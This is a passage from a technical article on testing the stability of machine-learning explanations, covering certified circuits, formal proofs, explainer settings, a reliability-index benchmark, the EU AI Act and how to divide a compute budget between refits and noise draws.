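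3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share $\tau$. A statistical test makes sure that sampling error doesn't decide the outcome.
4. If neither applies, abstain, which leaves the component out of the certified circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ additions, removals or substitutions in the set of examples, where

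$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

The formula comes from comparing two sets of examples that differ by $r$ edits. With probability at least $p^r$, the random deletions remove everything that differs, and the algorithm receives the same examples either way. So a component's share of the votes can change by at most $1-p^r$. If the share started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge 0.5$, and solving this for $r$ gives the formula. For images, Anani and colleagues use $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which gives $r=1$.

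The argument proves only that the majority stays on the same side, with an overall confidence of 99.9%. The paper's theorem is that the decision to include the component also stays the same, and this can fail. Suppose an algorithm includes a certain neuron unless one particular photograph is among the examples. Before the photograph is added, the neuron appears in every run. Afterwards, it appears only in the 60% of runs where the random deletions remove the photograph. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so a new run would abstain and drop the neuron.

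For language tasks, Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits. These use $p=0.99$ with 100 prompts, so a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. A component could then pass a threshold of 85% or more only if the algorithm also selected it without any data, or if the software redrew empty sets, which the proof doesn't cover. Their guarantee of nine edits for the indirect-object task is more believable because it uses $p=0.95$, which leaves fewer than 1% of runs empty.

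They also repeated the certification 40 times with different seeds for 100 image classes. The circuits for the same class had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. Because only the random deletions changed between repeats, this shows that 1,000 runs are enough to give nearly the same votes. It does not show whether the circuit would stay the same with new photographs or a retrained network. In a separate test with new photographs, certified circuits had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones on most of the datasets.

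Anani and colleagues emphasise that certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. Circuits with 34% of the components of ResNet-101 (a convolutional network) classified 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. But they tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every photograph would score 100%.

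On a collection of especially difficult photographs, the full network was right on 7% and the certified circuits were right on 94%, so the circuits' answers differed from the network's on at least 87%. Such a circuit may be a useful detector, but it doesn't reproduce the network behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Proofs for a fixed circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer different worst-case guarantees. One is that the circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a continuous region. Another covers a continuous range of values for the activations the tester swaps in, and a third concerns whether the circuit is as small as possible.

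The guarantee about swapped activations makes the test depend less on a single corrupted prompt. Suppose a circuit contributes 1 to an output, the rest of the network contributes $b$, and the prediction stays the same as long as the total exceeds 0.5. Testing one corrupted prompt with $b=-0.3$ shows only that the circuit passes for that value. A proof for all $b$ between −0.4 and 0.4 covers every corruption that keeps $b$ in this range. The researcher still has to choose the range, and the circuit would fail under a corruption outside it with $b=-0.6$.

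In experiments on several vision models, Hadad and colleagues' algorithms produced circuits with much stronger robustness guarantees than standard methods did. Anani and colleagues point out that proofs of these guarantees are practical only for small networks and simple image collections. The proofs also concern a circuit already found, so a search on other examples could return a different circuit with an equally valid proof.

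### When the network itself changes

All these experiments search for circuits in networks that have already been trained. Retraining would be a harder test, but the Jaccard index of edges isn't suited to it because the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 3 in one network may do what head 8 does in another. If a circuit in GPT-2 small uses one of the 12 heads in each layer, the head numbers in a given layer would match only one time in 12 between two retrained networks with the same mechanism. A tester has to match components by what they do before comparing circuits.

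The same difficulty arises when researchers build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Training it again with a new seed can produce different directions even if the original network stays the same. The tester can pair each direction with the most similar one from the second run and count the close matches, but the count depends on the cut-off. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 counts as a match at a cut-off of 0.7 but not at 0.9. One autoencoder may also have a single feature for animals where the other has separate features for cats and dogs, and one-to-one matching would treat at least one of these as new.

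## Deciding which changes to test

Two analysts who search for circuits in the same network can choose different, reasonable settings and reach different conclusions. Anyone who tests an explanation's stability must also choose what to change, by how much, and how many times. People often make these choices out of habit or convenience, but the right ones depend on what the explanation is for.

### Defaults, copied settings and cost

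A tutorial for Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, examines faithfulness correlation. This measure masks random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls furthest when the masked pixels have high scores. A user can load it without choosing any settings, but the software then prints a warning to choose the fill-in value, the number of masked pixels and the number of sets drawn carefully, because the result probably depends on them.

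The tutorial shows how much the settings matter. Its saved results contain scores for three explainers, applied to a small network trained on CIFAR-10, under 720 combinations of settings. In one case, changing only whether the test took absolute values of the attribution scores moved the gradient from the best of the three explainers (0.025) to the worst (−0.063). This reversal is odd, because the tutorial's code already makes the gradient's scores positive. The saved results cover more settings than the code does, so they may come from an earlier version. Someone who accepts the defaults sees results for only one combination and can't know whether others would give similar results.

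Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, point out that people often choose an explainer's own settings arbitrarily or by trial and error. They varied the settings of several explainers on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. By default, SmoothGrad averages over 50 noisy copies of an image. On one photograph, chosen because it showed the largest gap between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, maps made with 100 to 800 copies had an average structural similarity to the default map of 0.36 for the ordinary network and 0.92 for the adversarially trained one. They also found that average accuracy scores over the whole dataset didn't reflect how much individual explanations changed.

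Copying the noise size from an earlier paper is also risky. Bansal and colleagues write theirs as $N(0, 0.1)$, where 0.1 could again be a variance or a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the noise is about three times as strong. The strength of the noise also depends on how pixel values are scaled. The Quantus tutorial rescales them from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.1 is half as strong, relative to the range from black to white, as it is on images scaled from 0 to 1.

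Noise takes less compute to test than other changes. Each noise draw requires one more run of the explainer, while each retraining test requires training a new model. Noise is therefore a sensible place to start, but another change may matter more to the person who will use the explanation.

### Four uses

A test should include some changes that the explanation ought to withstand and some that ought to alter it. Without the second kind, an explainer that always returns the same scores would pass.

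| Use | Should withstand | Should alter the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one decision of a fixed model | reruns of the explainer; ordinary measurement error | an input change that moves the output; a different model |
| Monitoring a model that is updated | updates that leave the model's reasons unchanged | an update that makes it rely on other features |
| A scientific claim about the data | fresh samples, new seeds, other good models | a different population; scrambled outcomes |
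| An audit | another competent analyst's settings; attempts at concealment | a model that uses a forbidden feature |

A rejected loan applicant needs to know why one particular model refused the loan. Retraining isn't a relevant test here, because it produces a different model, whose explanation doesn't describe that decision. Noise is relevant if it imitates real errors in the application. Suppose reported incomes are typically wrong by 500 euros and incomes vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. The noise added to standardised incomes should then have a standard deviation of 0.025. A value of 0.1 copied from elsewhere would simulate errors of 2,000 euros.

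The explanation should still change when the model's output does. Sengupta and colleagues prove that if an explanation has to change at least in proportion to the output, it can't be stable at an input where the output jumps.

For a model that the bank updates every month, the natural test is the bank's own update procedure, whether that means continuing from the old weights or starting again. As a control, the bank can retrain on last month's data with new seeds. If those refits drift from one another by 0.30 on average and the real update produces a drift of 0.32, the new data probably had little effect. A drift of 0.60 would deserve investigation, but the explainer may not be at fault. The new model may have picked up a shortcut, which a good explanation should expose. The bank can check whether the explainer exposes shortcuts by training a model on data with a known one.

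A scientific claim has to hold under changes to both the data and the model, since it isn't about any one fitted model. Scrambling the outcomes is a good contrasting test because it destroys any real relationship. In the two-feature example with 100 points, the true coefficients differ by 0.5. After scrambling, the fitted coefficients differ by more than that in about 84% of refits, so a difference of 0.5 is no evidence that feature 1 matters more. But the true sum of the coefficients, 1.5, is about eight standard deviations from what scrambled data produce, so the data do support the claim that the two thermometers together predict the outcome.

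According to Mahale, an audit is only worth commissioning if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. The explanation should therefore withstand any reasonable change of settings. The company may also want to hide something, so random noise is too weak a test and a deliberate search for failures is more appropriate. The auditor can also train a model that uses, for example, gender, and explain it in the same way. If the explanation doesn't reveal that this model uses gender, a clean result for the company's model is little evidence that it doesn't.

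### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues' index scores each kind of change separately as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the drift, so a score of 1 means no drift. It has five components:

- noise added to the input
- redundancy, when one feature becomes a near copy of another
- model updates, which cover retrained models and successive versions saved during training
- distribution shift, measured by the average explanation on two sets of data
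- time, measured by the explanations of successive inputs in a sequence

A user can merge the scores using their mean, weighted mean, minimum or geometric mean. Sengupta and colleagues recommend the ordinary mean and advise reporting the lowest score alongside it, because a good average can hide one very bad component. A merged score also can't show which change caused a problem. Popoola and Sheppard's combination of noise and masking in *MESD* has the same drawback.

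The main benchmark uses brain recordings (EEG), movement data from phone sensors, and electricity demand in Norway, with ten seeds and 500 draws. It leaves out distribution shift. Besides Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the benchmark includes DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network, and permutation importance, which measures how much the error rises when a feature's values are shuffled.

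| Data | Explainer | Noise | Redundancy | Time | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| | SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| | DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.026 | 0.968 |
| | Permutation | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.475 | 0.832 |
| Phone sensors | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.323 |
| | SHAP | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.011 | −0.289 |
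| | DeepLIFT | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 0.782 |
| | Permutation | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.418 | 0.833 |
| Electricity | Integrated Gradients | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.931 |
| | SHAP | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.875 | 0.559 |
| | DeepLIFT | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.925 |
| | Permutation | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.930 |

Sengupta and colleagues probably mislabel these numbers as drifts. A drift of 0.997 would be a bad result, but in an appendix they treat the same 0.997 as a nearly perfect noise score. SHAP's −0.289 can't be a distance or equal $1/(1+\Delta)$, but it could be a cosine similarity, which is how they describe the model-update score elsewhere.

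The time column is the most confusing. The main text treats Integrated Gradients' 0.024 on EEG as a drift and converts it into an excellent score of 0.977, but the appendix describes the EEG results for time as poor. The appendix's reading is more plausible, because random explanations have a value of 0.004 in this column and would be steadier than Integrated Gradients if the values were drifts.

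If the numbers are scores, noise and redundancy hardly disturb any explainer except SHAP on the phone data. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that redundancy is a dominant cause of failure. The weak results are for time on the EEG and phone data, and for some model updates.

A low time score isn't always bad, because the explanation of the model's output should change when, for example, someone stops walking and sits down. In the constant-explainer experiment described earlier, the gradient multiplied by the input had a time score of only 0.21, although its top features predicted best. An explainer that gave every input the same average attribution had a perfect time score but an $R^2$ of only 0.23.

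#### Scores that are perfect by construction

The benchmark also includes mutual information and HSIC, which both measure how strongly a feature and the output depend on each other. Computing mutual information once for a whole dataset gives each feature a single score, whatever the input. Adding noise to an input can't change these scores, so mutual information does perfectly on the noise test regardless of the quality of its explanations.

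That argument doesn't cover the experiments, though. Sengupta and colleagues estimated the two measures separately around each input, and such local scores can change from one input to another. For example, if a model multiplies two features, then near the input (1, 0.1), with very small noise, the mutual information with the output is about 0.005 for feature 1 and 2.3 for feature 2. Near (0.1, 1), these values swap. Both measures have a value of exactly 1 for noise, redundancy and time throughout the benchmark, but a footnote describes these as reference values, not measured drifts, so they aren't evidence of stability.

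Sengupta and colleagues' own explainer, MCIR, has zero drift in every column, also by construction. It scores a feature by the information that the feature adds to its most correlated neighbours:

$$\text{MCIR}_i=\frac{I(Y;X_i\mid X_\Phi)}{I(Y;X_i\mid X_\Phi)+I(Y;X_\Phi,X_i)},$$

where $Y$ is the output and $X_\Phi$ the neighbours. If two thermometers always show the same reading, neither adds anything to the other, and both score 0 even if the output depends on nothing else. Removing one of them raises the other's score to 0.5. MCIR therefore fails the redundancy test in this case, despite its reported drift of zero.

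Integrated Gradients can fail the main version of the redundancy test because it splits credit fairly between duplicates. In this version, the tester deletes the duplicate's score and compares the remaining scores with an explanation of the merged input. Suppose a model multiplies two identical readings, both equal to 1, by 0.75 and adds the results. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each reading a score of 0.75. The merged reading is 2 and its score is 1.5, but deleting the duplicate's score leaves only 0.75. Adding the two scores instead would give a perfect match. The benchmark's high redundancy scores suggest that the experiments used a different version of the test, and an appendix does define one.

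Distribution shift can also make the reliability score misleading. Suppose the average of feature 1 rises by 0.5 in the new data, while the model $x_1+0.5x_2$ and SHAP's reference data stay the same. The average SHAP score of feature 1 rises from 0 to 0.5, and the reliability score falls to 0.67, although every explanation is correct. The reliability score can also be perfect when the explanations have changed, because if SHAP scores rise for half the customers and fall by the same amount for the other half, the average stays the same.

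#### The effect of units

The score $1/(1+\Delta)$ depends on the units of the attributions because it adds the drift $\Delta$ to 1. If the explanations of an electricity forecast drift by 0.5 megawatts, the score is 0.67. The same drift is 500 in kilowatts, which gives a score of 0.002, and 0.0005 in gigawatts, which gives a score of 0.9995.

Switching units can reorder the explainers when a user averages scores for several kinds of change, but not when the user looks at a single kind, because a larger drift always means a lower score. Suppose explainer A drifts by 0.1 under noise and 3 under model updates, and explainer B drifts by 1 under both. A has the higher mean score, 0.58 against 0.50. If larger units divide every attribution by 10, B has the higher mean, 0.91 against 0.88.

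Sengupta and colleagues allow for this by dividing the drift by the size of the original explanation or by using the cosine distance. They report that explainers ranked similarly under three distance measures, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. Both methods remove the units, but dividing by the explanation's size exaggerates drift when the scores are near zero, and the cosine distance ignores a change that doubles every score. Normalising attributions can also distort or destroy information in them, according to Quantus.

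### Guarding against a flattering test

*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2020) makes stability one of three principles for trustworthy data analysis, along with predictability and computability. A conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the data, the model and the analyst's other choices. The analyst has to document each change and argue that it suits the problem. Yu and Kumbier's procedure first discards models that predict poorly, then shows how the result varies across the rest.

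The argument for each change has to come from the subject matter. An ordinary bootstrap, for example, may suit a survey of unrelated people but not hourly temperatures, because it would treat each hour as independent of the next. But which changes count as "reasonable" is open to interpretation, and an analyst who wants a stable result can usually find an argument for mild ones. Writing the argument down doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers object to the argument.

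Researchers who are free to choose the test settings can make an explainer look more stable than its rivals when it isn't. Suppose five explainers are equally stable, and a researcher who developed one of them tries ten settings. If the rankings are independent of each other, that explainer has an 89% chance of coming first under at least one setting. In practice the rankings are related, so the chance is usually lower. Mahale compares this to a problem in psychology, where undisclosed flexibility in the analysis lets researchers present almost anything as significant.

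Registering the test in advance limits this freedom. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the thresholds and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. A dated log records every departure from the plan and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. However, registration doesn't ensure that the plan is good. Mahale's plan included a rule that left more than half of the combinations without a circuit, even though a small trial run had already revealed the problem.

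A tester can also report the result over a range of strengths. The function $|x|$ from earlier shows why this helps. The table compares the average drift of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad at $x = 0.1$. SmoothGrad here averages over noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Test noise | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The plain gradient is more stable under the weaker noise, because that noise almost never reaches the kink at zero, but SmoothGrad is more stable under the stronger noise. Someone who reported only one row could therefore recommend either explainer, depending on the row they chose.

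The most thorough safeguard is to report the results for every defensible setting. Mahale counts a setting as defensible only if it appears in published software, which stops an analyst from inventing convenient ones. The percentages still depend on how many versions of each option the analyst includes, so they describe the chosen grid and not a random sample of analysts. For this reason, Mahale calculates no p-values across the settings.

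Pooling all the settings can also mislead. Among circuits of the same size, Mahale's disagreement rate is lower than the rate for random circuits (27.5% against 42.3%), but the overall rate is higher (73.2% against 67.7%), which makes the search look worse than chance. A report should therefore show results for important groups of settings separately as well as together.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

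European law requires some explanations but doesn't specify how to test them. Mahale quotes the relevant passages from the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to include in their technical documentation "the general logic of the AI system" (point 2(b)) and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs (point 2(e)). Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

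None of these passages specifies a stability test, a kind of change or a level of agreement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, but this applies to their performance, not to the stability of their explanations. A company could satisfy the wording with an explanation that would change after the next retraining. That may be acceptable under Article 86, because the person is entitled to an explanation of a decision that one model has already helped to make. It is more worrying for technical documentation, which should describe the system as the company continues to use it.

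The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the rules that classify them apply.

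Mahale proposes a rule that regulators could add. Evidence would be fit to file only if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of all defensible settings produce the most common claim, with $\alpha$ at 5, 10 or 20%. The circuits on GPT-2 small failed at every level, since only 41.1% of settings produced their most common claim. The simplest statement for an affected person, which has only two possible versions, also failed at every level, at 72.9%, and pairs of analysts would disagree about it 39.5% of the time.

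The loosest version of the rule allows more disagreement than it seems to. If 80% of the settings give the same claim, two analysts who choose settings at random will disagree 32 to 36% of the time, depending on how the remaining claims are distributed. Mahale's own plan treats any disagreement rate above 20% as a sign of instability, so the same evidence could be both unstable and fit to file. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the disagreement rate is at most about 10%, which is closer to what people expect of an audit.

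### Dividing a limited budget

A tester who wants to know how much explanations drift under both retraining and noise has to divide the available computing time between models and draws. Suppose the measured drift varies between refits with a variance of 0.04, and between noise draws on the same model with a variance of 0.01. With $M$ refits and $K$ draws on each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{0.04}{M}+\frac{0.01}{MK}.$$

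One model with 1,000 draws gives a variance of 0.04001, or a standard error of 0.20. Twenty refits with 50 draws each (also 1,000 in total) give a variance of 0.00201, or a standard error of about 0.045. More draws on the single model would hardly reduce its error, because they provide no information about how other models behave.

Refits cost more than draws, so the number of draws isn't the whole cost. If a refit costs $c$ times as much as a draw, the most efficient number of draws per refit is

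$$K=\sqrt{c\times\frac{0.01}{0.04}}.$$

If one refit takes as much compute as 400 draws, the best choice is ten draws per refit. Twenty-one refits with ten draws each give a variance of 0.00195, slightly lower than twenty refits with 50 draws each, and use about 4% less compute. Even a tester with only enough compute for one model and 1,000 draws would do better to train three models and use 66 draws on each, which cuts the variance to about 0.013.

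This calculation applies only if the question is about models the procedure might produce. For a decision one fixed model has already made, the variance between refits is irrelevant. The average over 1,000 noise draws then has a variance of only 0.00001, and training more models would waste the budget.

In practice, the tester has to estimate both variances from a small trial. If the averages from five refits, with ten draws each, have a variance of 0.041, the noise draws account for 0.001 of that and the refits for the other 0.04. Five refits give only a rough estimate. Under the usual normal assumption, the true variance between refits could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate.

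### What a report should state

A bank that tests its explanations of loan refusals could report the following:

- **Purpose:** the explanations are for applicants refused by the model now in use, so the test doesn't include retraining.
- **Changes and reasons:** the noise on income has a standard deviation of 500 euros, because checks against payslips found errors of about that size.
- **Contrasting changes:** the bank also tested changes that should alter the explanation, such as an income high enough to reverse the decision, and reports whether they did.
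- **Distance:** the scores are in percentage points of the predicted risk of default, without normalisation.
- **Controls:** the drift between repeated runs on unchanged applications appears next to the drift under noise.
- **Counts:** the bank gives the number of applicants, models and draws separately, with the retention rate if it discarded any changed inputs.
- **Results:** each kind of change has its own result, with the spread across applicants as well as the average.
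- **Other settings:** the report lists every setting the bank tried, says which ones it chose before seeing any results, and includes the unfavourable ones.
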